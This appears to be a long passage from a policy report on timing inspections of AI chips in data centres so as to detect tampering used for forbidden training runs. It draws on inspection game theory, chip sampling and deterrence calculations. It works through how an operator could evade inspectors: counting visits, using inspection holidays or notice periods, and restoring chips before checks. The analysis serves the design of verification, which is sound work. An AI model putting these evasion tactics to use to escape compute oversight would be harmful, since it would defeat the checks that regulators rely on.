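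According to Avenhaus and Krieger, random dates would do as well as the announced ones if they had the same averages. This holds only because their operator starts a violation either at the beginning of the year or when a visit takes place. Suppose an inspector with one visit tosses a coin to choose between day 1 and day 359. The average is day 180, as required. But an operator free to start at any time would wait to see whether the inspector came on day 1. If the inspector came, the operator would have 359 days until the year-end check. If not, it could start on day 2 and have 357 days until the visit. Against such an operator, an inspector has to keep random dates close to evenly spaced.

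An inspector who does not know whether the operator can watch the visits should plan as if it can. Avenhaus and Krieger recommend this as the cautious choice because the hybrid-sequential model gives the longest delay of the four models they solve in detail. A published timetable of evenly spaced visits would therefore be reasonable for a data centre with seals that the operator cannot replace. Random dates would help only with checks that the operator cannot see.

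### Detection before a deadline

A short average delay in detection helps little if the harm is complete before the inspector arrives. Under the *critical-time* objective, the inspector succeeds if they find the violation within a fixed time after it starts, and fails otherwise.

The idea comes from the IAEA's conversion times, which are estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Avenhaus and Krieger give times from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. If inspectors discover a diversion within that time, other states can still try to stop the state from building a weapon. After that, they may have to accept that it has one.

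The deadline changes the best dates. In their earlier study, Avenhaus and Krieger find that an inspector who makes one visit a year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, should choose each date with a probability of one third if the visit never misses tampering and the deadline for detection is one quarter. An inspector who wanted the shortest average delay would instead use probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth. Under the deadline, a delay of two quarters is as bad as a delay of four, so the inspector has to make timely detection equally likely for each of the first three quarters, which limits the chance to one third. The year-end check covers the last quarter.

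Avenhaus and Krieger nevertheless prefer to minimise the average delay in practice, mainly because governments may take weeks or months to respond seriously to a violation, much longer than some of the conversion times. Detection just before the deadline could then come too late to help, so the deadline would no longer separate success from failure.

For AI chips, a natural deadline is the time needed to finish a forbidden training run. In the example of the 50,000-chip data centre, that is 29 days from the start of the tampering. If the tampering leaves a lasting trace, 12 evenly spaced visits and a year-end check guarantee detection in time, since the intervals are about 28 days. An inspector limited to three visits could pick three of those 12 dates at random. The chance of detection in time would be 25%, provided the operator could not watch the visits and wait until all three were over.

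This kind of deadline also depends on how quickly someone can switch off the chips. If that takes a week, the inspector has 22 days rather than 29, and 12 visits a year are too few to guarantee detection in time.

### What happens if the trace does not last

All these results depend on evidence of tampering surviving until the next visit, or until the year-end check if no visits remain. If the operator can erase that evidence before then, the formulas overstate the protection, because they count violations the inspector never finds as violations found late.

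Suppose a violation lasts 30 days, including the time to restore the chips, and the date of the single visit is drawn by Diamond's rule. If the operator starts on the first day, the visit has an 8.7% chance of falling within those 30 days. In the other 91.3% of cases, the operator restores the chips before any inspector arrives and the year-end check finds nothing, so the average detection delay of 132 days no longer applies.

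The operator can also do better than starting on the first day. Diamond's inspector makes no visits after day 228 because the year-end check will find any later tampering. But an operator who can restore the chips in a day can use the remaining 132 days for four complete 30-day violations with no risk of a visit. Protecting against reversible violations therefore requires a different rule for choosing dates, one that leaves no part of the year safe for the operator.

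## Choosing dates when the operator can erase the trace

If the operator can erase the trace, the inspector needs to choose dates that maximize the chance of a visit during the violation, whenever the operator starts it.

### Three secret visits in twelve windows

The year is divided into *m* windows, each as long as one violation. In the example a violation takes 30 days, so a 360-day year has 12 windows. The operator commits one violation, which fills one window. The inspector makes *k* visits without notice, and the operator learns nothing about them until the year ends. A visit in the same window as the violation always finds it. The best chance of detection the inspector can guarantee is *k*/*m*, as shown by a short original derivation that extends the coin toss between two months.

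If the inspector picks *k* of the *m* windows at random, with every combination equally likely, each window has a *k*/*m* chance of a visit. The operator faces that chance whichever window it chooses for tampering.

The operator can also pick its window at random, with equal probability for each. The inspector's *k* visits cover at most *k* of the *m* windows, so the chance that one of them falls in the same window as the violation is at most *k*/*m*, however the visits are scheduled. This is the highest probability the inspector can guarantee. With 12 windows and three visits, it is 25%.

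A violation need not start at the beginning of a window. Suppose the inspector picks three windows by lot and then a random day in each, and the operator starts in the middle of a window. The violation then covers half of that window and half of the next. Sometimes two visits fall within the violation, which wastes one of them, so the chance of detection drops to 23.9%. The inspector can get back to 25% by drawing one number between 1 and 30 and using that day in all three windows. The possible dates are then exactly 30 days apart, so every 30-day violation contains one of them. But this method is safe only for checks that the operator does not notice, because an operator who sees the first visit fall on day 17 of a window knows that the others will fall on day 17 too, and can fit a slightly shorter violation between two possible dates.

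A constant-hazard schedule with an average of three visits a year has a 22.1% chance of catching the same violation. It does worse than a fixed quota because it sometimes puts two visits in the same 30 days. It would need an average of 3.45 visits a year to reach 25%. The fixed quota looks like the better choice on these figures, but they hold only if the operator doesn't count the visits already made and use that count to time the violation.

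### What the operator gains by counting visits

Suppose an agreement allows exactly three visits a year, so that both sides know the cost in advance, and the inspector picks the windows at random. An operator whose staff see the inspectors come and go can wait until the third visit is over, then tamper in any remaining window that year without risk of an inspection.

The third visit falls in the last window of the year in 25% of years. In the other 75%, the operator gets at least one safe window. Over all years, the operator averages 2.25 safe windows a year, or about 67 days. The inspector never catches this operator, so the 25% that used to be the chance of detection is now only the chance that the operator gets no safe window that year.

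Counting visits also helps the operator before the third one. If two visits come in the first two windows, only one remains for the next ten, and the chance of a visit in each falls to 10%. If no visit has come by the end of the ninth window, the operator knows that each of the last three windows will have one, and stays honest during them.

### Dresher's game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) restates this as a game in which the inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. The operator can count the visits and commits at most one violation.

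The solution works backwards from the end of the year. Let *w*(*m*, *k*) be the operator's expected gain when *m* windows and *k* visits remain. An undetected violation is worth 1 to the operator, a detected one costs it *b*, and honest behaviour brings 0. In each window the two sides decide at the same time, with these results for the operator:

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
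| Inspector visits | *w*(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) | −*b* |
| Inspector stays away | *w*(*m* − 1, *k*) | 1 |

If the inspector has no visits left, the operator can violate safely, so *w*(*m*, 0) = 1. If the inspector has a visit for every remaining window, the operator complies and gains nothing. In all other cases the inspector visits with a probability *p* that makes complying and violating equally attractive:

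*p* × *w*(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × *w*(*m* − 1, *k*) = (1 − *p*) − *p* × *b*

Take three windows, one visit and a penalty equal to the gain, so that *b* = 1.

- With one window and one visit left, the inspector comes for certain and the operator's gain is 0.
- With two windows and one visit left, an operator who complies now gets a safe window later if the visit comes now, so its expected gain is *p*. If it violates now, it expects (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the gain is then 1/3.
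- With three windows and one visit left, complying now brings *p* + (1 − *p*)/3, and violating now brings 1 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/4, and the gain is 1/2.

The inspector therefore visits in the first window with probability 1/4. If there was no visit in the first window, they visit in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise they visit in the third. Over the whole year, the three windows have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last window gets twice the weight because only a visit there leaves the operator no safe time afterwards. If all three windows were equally likely, an operator who waited for the visit would find a safe window in two years out of three, rather than one year out of two.

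Von Stengel gives a general formula. With C(*m*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* windows out of *m*, the operator's gain from a single violation is C(*m* − 1, *k*) divided by the sum of C(*m*, *i*) × *b*^(*k* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *k*. For 12 windows and three visits, that is 165/(220 + 66*b* + 12*b*² + *b*³). An operator who complies until the visits run out has the same expected gain, so the formula also gives the share of years in which a patient operator finds a safe window:

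| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of a visit in the first window | Share of years with a safe window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 22% | 55% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |

With no penalty, the result is the same as choosing the windows at random. With a heavy penalty, a small risk of being caught is enough to deter the operator early in the year, so the inspector can save the visits for later. This nearly closes the gap after the last visit, but only if the operator fears the penalty as much as the inspector assumes. A state that wants a forbidden model and does not mind being caught could break the rules in the first window with a 91% chance of success.

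### Repeated violations

An operator who can restore the chips can also modify them again. Von Stengel extends the game to several violations, each with its own reward. In one of his examples, the most valuable violation is the theft that gives a state enough nuclear material for a bomb. Detection ends the game, and the operator loses *b* times the reward for the detected violation but keeps its earlier gains. In the table of choices above, the 1 in the bottom right corner becomes the reward for the current violation plus the value of continuing the game with one fewer violation left.

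The inspector cannot know whether the operator committed a violation in a window that had no visit, but von Stengel proves that the inspector does not need to know. For a given *b*, the best probability of a visit depends only on how many windows and visits remain, and the inspector can use the schedule for a single violation however many the operator intends. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. If the rewards differ but the fine is always the same, the best schedule depends on past violations that the inspector never saw.

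An operator who tries to violate in all 12 windows completes an average of 2.25 violations before the inspector catches it. An operator who waits for the third visit has the same average number of safe windows. If all violations are worth the same and detection brings no penalty beyond ending the game, the two strategies are equally good for the operator.

Von Stengel also considers an inspector who publicly commits to the visit probabilities, using something like a roulette wheel that both sides can check. Commitment improves the inspector's result because the operator then complies as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, the operator still violates as often as it can. As a possible extension of the model, von Stengel mentions a treaty that would fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number.

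### A constant hazard rate

The constant-hazard schedule is the simplest rule of that kind. The inspector can run it with a daily random draw that has a 1-in-120 chance of triggering a visit. The chance of a visit in the next 30 days is then the same on the first day of the year, the day after a visit, and after a year without one, so the operator has no safer period to wait for.

The inspector can also draw the gaps between visits directly. A computer picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and the next visit comes −120 × ln(*u*) days after the last one. A *u* of 0.9 gives 13 days, 0.5 gives 83 and 0.1 gives 276.

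If the hazard rate varied over the year, the operator could time a violation for a stretch when the risk was below average. The dates 30 days apart, described above, prevent this for violations of exactly 30 days but not for shorter ones. Only a constant rate gives the same protection at every moment against violations of every length.

A constant rate also takes away most of the benefit of being able to restore the chips. If visits come without notice, every day with modified chips carries the same risk, so an operator who restores them between two periods of illicit use loses three days without reducing its risk of detection. It does better to continue until it has finished. However, only more visits can make detection likely. With three a year, almost four out of five 30-day violations still succeed.

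Random timing makes the workload uneven. A data centre would get no visit at all in 5% of years, and six or more in 8%. One gap in 18 would be shorter than a week, and an honest operator might see the second visit as harassment. People drafting an agreement will want to even this out with a minimum gap between visits or a maximum number per year. How much this reduces the chance of catching violations depends on the figures. A rule against returning within 60 days gives the operator time for two complete violations after every visit. A one-week rule, with the rate otherwise unchanged, lowers the chance of catching a violation that starts straight after a visit from 22.1% to 17.4%. A three-day rule doesn't help the operator in the example, who needs three days just to modify and restore the chips. A maximum of three visits a year brings back the full problem of the quota, while a maximum of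 six matters only in the 8% of years that reach it.

An inspector with many sites can budget more easily. At this rate, 20 data centres would get an average of 60 visits a year, and the total would fall between 45 and 75 in about 19 years out of 20.

### Visits that deter and visits that inform

Economists have also arrived at constant hazard rates, by looking for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the inspected party honest. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random moments, and the firm's effort makes improvement more likely. The firm's profits depend on its reputation. A regulator commits to a schedule of inspections, pays for each one, and publishes the result.

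If the regulator cares only about making the firm work hard, the cheapest schedule is random with a constant hazard rate. If the firm knew the dates, it would have much more reason to make an effort just before an inspection than just after one. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, for instance to discover a safety problem in time, regular intervals are better. A second inspection soon after the first would reveal little, because quality has probably not changed.

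A regulator who wants both should keep two lists. Firms go on the first list after an inspection and have a "holiday" of fixed length, during which nobody inspects them. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of them immediately and moves the rest to the second list, where inspections come at a constant hazard rate.

Inspectors of AI chips would have both aims too. Sensors and seals can fail by accident, and an inspector will want to know how many still work. Regular maintenance visits work well for this, since an honest operator has no reason to hide a dead sensor. Merging these visits with the anti-tampering visits into one schedule with an inspection holiday would be a mistake. In the model, a firm still has some reason to work during a holiday, because quality changes slowly and today's effort may still show at the next inspection. An operator that can restore its chips in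 a day has no such reason to comply, and it could complete a violation within a 30-day holiday.

An inspector may also have too few visits to deter anyone. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests with the policing of speeding drivers and argues for concentrating incentives where people find it hard to comply. For pupils who struggle to learn, that means announcing exactly what the test will cover. Varas and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

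Suppose the operator complies only in windows where the chance of a visit is at least 40%. Three visits spread over 12 windows give each window a 25% chance, so the operator never complies. If the inspector announces that all three visits will fall within seven named windows, the chance in each of those rises to 43%, and the operator complies in those seven. Concentrating enforcement this way helps on roads, because drivers slow down where the police are and each slower mile has some benefit. It helps much less against an operator who wants to train one forbidden model and can do so in any of the other five windows. For AI chips, concentrating the visits makes sense only if a violation would do more harm at some times than at others.

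### When evidence lasts, random and regular visits can tie

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models inspections that reveal past behaviour as well as the current state. An employer hires someone for a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work brings breakthroughs at a rate λ_G, and shirking brings breakdowns at a rate λ_B. The employer cannot see whether the employee is working or shirking. The employer commits to a schedule of inspections, pays for each one, and ends the project if an inspection reveals shirking. The problem is to find the cheapest schedule that keeps the employee working throughout.

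In the basic version, evidence never disappears and inspections are perfect, so each inspection reveals all past shirking. If there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns, or if the two occur at equal rates, the best regular schedule and the best constant-hazard schedule cost the same. This is because both sides care less about events further in the future. A later inspection has a lower present cost to the employer but also deters the employee less, and both effects shrink at the same rate. Spreading the dates out therefore changes cost and deterrence in the same proportion. The result is consistent with that of Avenhaus and Krieger, in which an inspector loses nothing by announcing the dates when the operator watches the visits.

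Random and regular inspections no longer cost the same if shirking changes how long the project lasts. Someone who guards a nuclear plant mainly prevents breakdowns. If they shirk, the project may end soon, so a distant inspection hardly worries them. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate are then strictly cheaper, because there is always some chance of an immediate visit. A start-up founder mainly works towards a breakthrough, so shirking makes the project last longer. A distant inspection then still matters to the founder, and regular inspections are the cheapest.

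### A pause, and then a constant rate

Ball and Knoepfle then drop the assumption that inspections are perfect. Shirking now leaves evidence only occasionally, at a rate δ, but that evidence is permanent and any inspection will find it. A single day of shirking seldom leaves new evidence, so an employee who has just passed an inspection would probably also pass one the next day. Inspecting twice in quick succession therefore wastes money.

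If shirking raises the risk of a breakdown only a little, regular inspections are the cheapest. If it raises the risk a lot, the best schedule has a pause after every inspection. When the pause ends, the employer inspects at once with a certain probability. If no inspection happens then, the next one comes at a constant hazard rate. In one numerical example, the pause lasts 0.36 units of time, and workers who are not inspected when it ends wait another 0.45 on average. A higher δ shortens the pause, and with perfect inspections it disappears.

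This pause looks like the holiday of Varas and colleagues, but their regulator pauses because it wants to learn something from each visit, while the employer pauses because evidence takes time to build up. Neither reason applies to an operator who modifies thousands of chips in two days, since an inspector who checks every chip could find some of the modified ones on the first day.

### What changes when evidence can disappear

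In another variant, evidence still appears at a rate δ while the employee shirks, but it disappears at a rate ρ once the employee returns to work. The effect on the best schedule depends on how large ρ is.

If ρ is very small and evidence appears quickly, the earlier schedules mostly remain the best. Recovery matters only to an operator who shirks and then goes back to work, and when evidence lasts, it is usually more tempting to keep shirking until the next inspection.

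If ρ is large, an employee who knows the inspection date has an incentive to shirk for most of the interval and work just before the inspection, which Ball and Knoepfle compare to cramming for an exam. The April 2023 version of their paper gives an exact condition for a constant hazard rate to be the only optimal schedule, which is that ρ + λ_G is at least δ + λ_B. Without breakthroughs or breakdowns, the condition is that ρ is at least δ, so evidence has to disappear during honest work at least as fast as it appears during shirking. Random inspections are now strictly better in the cases where they were previously only as good as regular ones.

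There is also no longer a guaranteed pause between inspections, because inspections at a constant rate can come any length of time apart. A high rate of breakthroughs favoured regular inspections when evidence lasted, but now it makes the condition for random inspections easier to meet.

The condition does not cover every case of reversible tampering. In the data centre example, evidence appears almost as soon as the operator starts modifying chips, and takes a day to remove. If the inspector checks every chip, δ is much larger than ρ, and the theorem does not determine which schedule is cheapest. Inspections on known dates would still fail, because with evidence disappearing at a rate of one per day, an operator who returned to compliance a week before a visit would pass with a probability of 99.9%. The only open question is whether some other unpredictable schedule, perhaps one with a pause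 of a few days, could work as well as a constant hazard rate for less money.

### Inspectors who would rather not inspect

In the analysis so far, the inspector always keeps to the schedule. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, study an inspector who is not bound to it, and their results favour regular inspections.

In this model, a firm tries to comply with a rule but sometimes breaches it by accident, less often if it makes an effort. The firm knows whether it is in breach and reports this to the inspector. It pays fines while it admits to a breach, and a much larger fine if an inspection shows that it lied. When the inspector cannot commit to future inspections, the best arrangement makes the firm try its hardest and always tell the truth. The inspector then knows the result of every inspection beforehand and is tempted to skip it to save the cost. It still inspects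 because the firm would notice a missed inspection and stop making an effort. The firm can notice only if it knows the date. Under a random schedule, an inspector could skip visits for months and the firm would have no proof. The best policy is therefore to inspect at regular intervals, suspend inspections while the firm admits to a breach, and charge a lower fine if it reports a breach early.

If the inspector can commit, random visits at a constant rate cost strictly less than regular inspections, even though the firm still reports its own breaches. Self-reporting is therefore not what makes regular inspections best in this model when the inspector cannot commit. The faster a firm can move in and out of compliance, the greater the advantage of random inspections. As that speed increases, their cost falls towards a finite amount, while the cost of regular inspections rises without limit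 because a firm in breach today will probably be compliant again by the next known date. An operator who can restore its chips in a day is close to the fast end of this range.

The firm in the model is also unlike a determined violator. It falls into breach by accident, and a suitable system of fines gives it a reason to admit the breach. An operator secretly training a forbidden AI model would report full compliance every day. In the model, the firm also punishes an inspector who misses a visit by openly giving up its efforts to comply. A secret violator would not punish the inspector this way, because it would welcome the missed visit and say nothing.

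An agency that has found nothing at a site for five years will want to send its staff elsewhere. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study an inspector who can neither commit to a plan of inspections nor impose fines, and who visits only to learn the current state of the firm. Every inspection is followed by a break, because the inspector has just learned what they wanted to know. After a good result, trust is high, the firm stops making an effort, and random visits resume only when trust has fallen far enough. As a real example of such a break, they cite the US workplace safety agency, which specifies at least two years between consecutive inspections. An inspector who could commit would in the long run either visit at a fixed rate or not at all.

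Such a break is the safest time for reversible tampering, so an agreement should not let the inspector choose the dates. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to bind an inspector to a random schedule. One is to have one body schedule the visits and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the finance ministry's supervisory agency schedules audits, and the Bundesbank performs them. The schedulers do not bear the cost of an audit, so they have no reason to skip it. Handing both tasks to a contractor would not help, because the contractor would be just as tempted to skip visits.

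The other way is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of sites and publish the results. Nobody can tell from one data centre whether the inspector is doing the job, since a site that averages three visits a year will have none in one year out of 20. Across 20 such sites, an inspector who keeps to the schedule would average 60 visits a year and make fewer than 40 in less than 1% of years. A published total would therefore reveal serious neglect without giving away the next date.

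### Inspectors who travel between sites

An operator with several data centres can also learn something from where the inspectors are. *Patrolling games* model a guard who moves between sites and an attacker who needs a minimum time at one of them. The argument for *k*/*m* also applies to the simplest version. An operator with 20 sites and 12 windows at each can choose from 240 combinations of site and window. Sixty secret visits cover at most 60 of them, so the best guaranteed chance of detection is again 25%.

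Inspectors' travel time matters only if it is long compared with the violation. If the only inspection team needs a day to travel between any two sites, an operator who sees it at one data centre knows that the others can't be inspected for a day. That helps little with a violation that takes 30 days. If the whole violation took six hours, the operator could finish it at another site before the team arrived, so the inspector would need a separate team within reach of every site.

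## How many visits and chip checks it takes to deter

With three visits a year, a secret quota has a 25% chance of catching a 30-day violation, and a constant-hazard schedule has a 22.1% chance. Whether those odds would deter an operator depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an operator gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects, loses *L* if the inspector catches it, and gets zero for complying. If *p* is the overall chance of detection, an operator who violates can expect (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*. Violating stops paying when

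*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Inspections reach the deterrence threshold when the operator can expect less from breaking the rules than from keeping them. *Timely inspection and deterrence* applies this test. *L* is the operator's loss after subtracting whatever it keeps. If a forbidden model is worth *G* and nobody can take it away, a fine of 5*G* leaves a net loss of only 4*G*.

If *L* is 4*G*, the threshold is 20%. With 12 windows in the year, a secret quota of two visits gives 16.7% and falls short, while three visits give 25%. If *L* equals *G*, the threshold is 50% and the quota has to be six. Under a constant-hazard schedule without notice, the average number of visits needed is 12 × ln(1 + *G*/*L*):

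| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold | Visits a year, secret quota | Visits a year, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9*G* | 10% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4*G* | 20% | 3 | 2.7 |
| *G* | 50% | 6 | 8.3 |
| *G*/4 | 80% | 10 | 19.3 |

The quota figures hold only if the operator cannot count the visits. Data centre staff will usually notice inspectors, so the last column is safer to use.

Suppose an operator can choose how long to violate the rules, and its gain grows in proportion to the days of illicit use, while the loss stays fixed at four times the gain from 27 days. With three visits a year at a constant hazard, its best choice is 12 days of use, and it still expects to lose. Using more chips works better for the operator. If twice as many chips bring twice the gain and the loss stays the same, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%, which takes 4.9 visits a year to reach. Fines should therefore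 grow with the number of modified chips.

Nobody has estimated the gain from cheating (*G*) and the loss if caught (*L*) even for nuclear safeguards, and the gain from a forbidden AI model is hardly easier to estimate. An inspector with a fixed budget can instead work out how large the loss must be, relative to the gain, for the visits to deter tampering. At a constant hazard, one visit a year deters only if the loss is at least 11.5 times the gain. With three visits a year the minimum ratio is 3.5, and with 12 it is 0.6.

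If the tampering leaves a lasting trace, the inspector always finds it eventually, and the operator's gain depends on how long the violation runs. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the operator complies if the penalty exceeds the gain per day times the expected number of days until detection. With one announced visit in the middle of the year, the penalty has to exceed half the gain from a full year of violation. With a larger penalty, the inspector can choose from more dates. If the penalty is 60% of a year's gain, a visit on any date from day 144 to day 216 deters the operator.

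The inspector has similar freedom with reversible violations. If the threshold is 20%, each of the 12 windows needs a 20% chance of a visit, which adds up to 2.4 visits on average. An inspector with three visits can use the remaining 0.6 to raise the odds of a visit in months when a violation would do the most harm.

### Why an inspector should publish the odds

So far the inspector has chosen a probability of visiting and kept to it. The basic two-player inspection game shows what happens if nothing binds the inspector to that probability. In a single 30-day window, the inspector decides whether to visit and the operator decides whether to violate, neither knowing the other's choice. Suppose a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit and always detects a violation if there is one. An undetected violation does the inspector 40 units of harm, and a detected one does 20. The operator gains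 1 unit from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one.

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, operator 0 | Inspector −21, operator −4 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, operator 0 | Inspector −40, operator 1 |

If the inspector were sure the operator would comply, it would skip the visit to save the cost, and the operator would then violate. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector visits 20% of the time, which makes complying and violating equally good for the operator. The operator violates 5% of the time, because at that rate a visit prevents one unit of harm on average (5% of 20 units), which equals the cost of the visit.

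A heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often, but the operator still violates in 5% of windows, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs.

The inspector can prevent these violations by publicly committing to an inspection rate, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler from 1966, proves that committing to the same 20% gets full compliance. The operator is still indifferent between complying and violating at exactly 20%, but the inspector can make compliance the better choice by promising slightly more. The inspector visits about as often as before, yet the average loss per window falls from 2 units to 0.2 because the operator stops violating.

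### How many chips to check

These figures assume that a visit always finds a violation in progress. An inspector who checks only a sample may miss it. Let *M* be the number of chips in the data centre, *D* the number still modified and *s* the number the inspector checks. If the inspector picks the chips at random and recognises every modified one, the detection probability per visit is

*q* = 1 − C(*M* − *D*, *s*)/C(*M*, *s*),

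where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. This is the *hypergeometric* formula. The fraction is the chance that every chip in the sample is unmodified, and when the sample is a small part of the whole, it is close to (1 − *D*/*M*)^*s*.

An overall figure has to combine *q* with the chance that a visit comes in time. Under a secret quota, the chance of detection is *q* × *k*/*m*. Under a constant-hazard schedule with *k* visits in a 360-day year and an exposure window of *E* days, it is 1 − exp(−*q* × *k* × *E*/360). In the example with 50,000 chips, where the crew restores 200 an hour during the notice period, three visits a year give the following results:

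| Notice | Chips still modified | *q* with 50 checks | *q* with 500 checks | Overall, 50 checks | Overall, 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 99% | almost 100% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| 12 hours | 2,400 | 91% | almost 100% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| 23 hours | 200 | 18% | 87% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

Without notice, checking 50 chips is almost as good as checking all 50,000. With 23 hours' notice, even 500 checks a visit leave the overall chance of detection below a 20% threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 3.2 visits a year with 500 checks each, or about 15 visits a year with 50 checks each.

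The number of chips an inspector has to check depends on the share that are modified and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. For a 90% chance of finding at least one modified chip, that number is about 2.3 divided by the share. This comes to 23 chips if 9.6% are modified and about 570 if 0.4% are.

Inspectors can be less likely to find a modified chip if they pick whole servers at random than if they spread the same number of checks across more servers. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the operator has left every chip modified in 25 servers, 200 chips in total. Checking all the chips in 62 random servers, about 500 chips, gives only a 22% chance of finding a modified one. Checking one chip in each of 500 random servers raises that chance to 88%.

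### Many small visits or a few large ones

When tampering can be undone, how the checks are divided among visits matters a great deal, unlike in the store of sealed casks, where a broken seal stays broken and only the total number of checks mattered. Suppose an inspector can make 1,500 chip checks a year and gives no notice. If an operator modifies 4,800 chips for 30 days, three visits with 500 checks each have a 22% chance of catching it, while thirty visits with 50 checks each have a 92% chance. If the operator modifies only 200 chips for 30 days, the chance is about 20% with three visits and 37% with thirty.

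When many chips are modified, checking more than the first few dozen on a visit adds little, because the inspector needs to find only one. Making more visits helps more, since each is another chance to arrive while the chips are modified. Travel and security clearance limit the number of visits, though an inspector based near the data centre could make more.

Early work on AI verification focused on how many chips to check, since the number of visits mattered less. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips an inspector would have to sample for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. Each chip would save snapshots of the model at random moments, once every ten days on average, so almost every chip used for a month would hold evidence. For an owner of 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, a language model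 from 2020, would take 24,300 samples a year. Catching a run the size of PaLM, a 2022 model that took eight times as much computation, would take only about 3,000, because the run would occupy more chips.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. To catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips, inspectors would have to sample 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The chip numbers and model sizes are now out of date, but the method is still useful.

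Shavit's figures depend on the snapshots surviving. Under the same assumptions, sampling about 25 chips a month would give a 90% chance of catching the violation in the example, and the exact day of the inspection would not matter. If the operator can erase the evidence, a 90% chance takes about 28 unannounced visits a year, however many chips the inspector checks each time. A 2026 proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, applies random sampling to records of network traffic instead. The inspector picks a past output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation would have produced it.

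### What a clean record proves

Inspectors find nothing if inspections deter every violation, or if the operator always restores the chips before an inspection. The number of violations found is therefore a poor measure of how well a scheme works, and a rising number could mean either better inspections or weaker deterrence.

A clean record is still some evidence of compliance if the inspections can catch violations. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator commits one 30-day violation every year, and the inspector makes three visits a year at a constant hazard. The outsider should lower that figure to 8% after one clean year and to 3% after five. But if the notice period exceeds the restoration time, a violator passes as often as an honest operator, so the figure should stay at 10% no matter how many clean years follow.

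With the operator's consent, a separate team could measure *q* without waiting for a real violation by planting a few modified chips and seeing whether the inspectors find them.

Deterrence also depends on what the operator believes the chance of detection is. If it takes a 20% chance to deter an operator, one that believes the chance is 10% will violate even if the true chance is 22%. An inspector could exaggerate the chance, but an operator that has counted visits for several years will know roughly how often they come. Publishing the true inspection rate, and keeping to it, protects against violations by operators that would otherwise underestimate the chance of detection.

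### Violators who need to succeed only once

The threshold rises towards 100% as the loss shrinks relative to the gain. A government may have an *L* close to zero if it expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage and is strong enough to ignore sanctions. No realistic number of visits would deter such a government, so inspections could help only by catching the violation early enough for others to stop it.

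Suppose a state tries the same violation at three data centres, each with a 50% chance of detection. Inspectors have an 87.5% chance of catching at least one attempt, and the state has the same chance that at least one succeeds. These odds would probably deter a state that fears exposure, but probably not one that wants only one finished model and can keep the other sites running after the first discovery.

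### Concentrating visits on some sites

The case for concentrating scarce visits in certain months also applies to concentrating them at certain sites. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked and all 50 potential criminals offend. If they instead announce that they will check the 50 citizens with brown eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend.

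In the general model, people differ in how much they gain from crime, and the police know how those gains are distributed but not how much any particular person gains. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, one under heavier surveillance than the other. Policing everyone equally is best if each increase in policing reduces crime by less than the one before. Cracking down on one group helps if crime hardly responds to light policing but drops sharply as policing gets heavier.

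An inspector with 60 visits a year for 20 data centres can give each site three, but this deters none of them if the deterrence threshold is 50%. If the inspector instead announces that seven sites, drawn by lot, will share all 60 visits, each of the seven gets an average of 8.6 and has a reason to comply. With a threshold of 20%, spreading visits evenly is better, because 54 visits are enough to deter all 20 sites.

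Concentrating inspections on one group works only if people cannot switch groups, just as the citizens cannot change their eye colour. A company with several data centres, or a state that controls all 20, can move the violation to a site outside the crackdown. Concentration therefore suits independent operators who cannot easily borrow each other's chips.

Eeckhout and colleagues apply their model to speed controls in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using records of 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003. The police announced which stretch of motorway they would watch and during which six hours, but usually hid the radar. Chip inspectors could likewise announce which sites they would visit more often and keep the dates secret. The radar recorded every passing vehicle, so the police knew how many drivers were speeding. Eeckhout and colleagues could therefore estimate how much speeding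 additional enforcement would prevent, and they judged its benefit in lives saved to be close to its cost. AI chip inspectors have no comparable count of the violations they fail to detect.

### Fines under announced and surprise inspections

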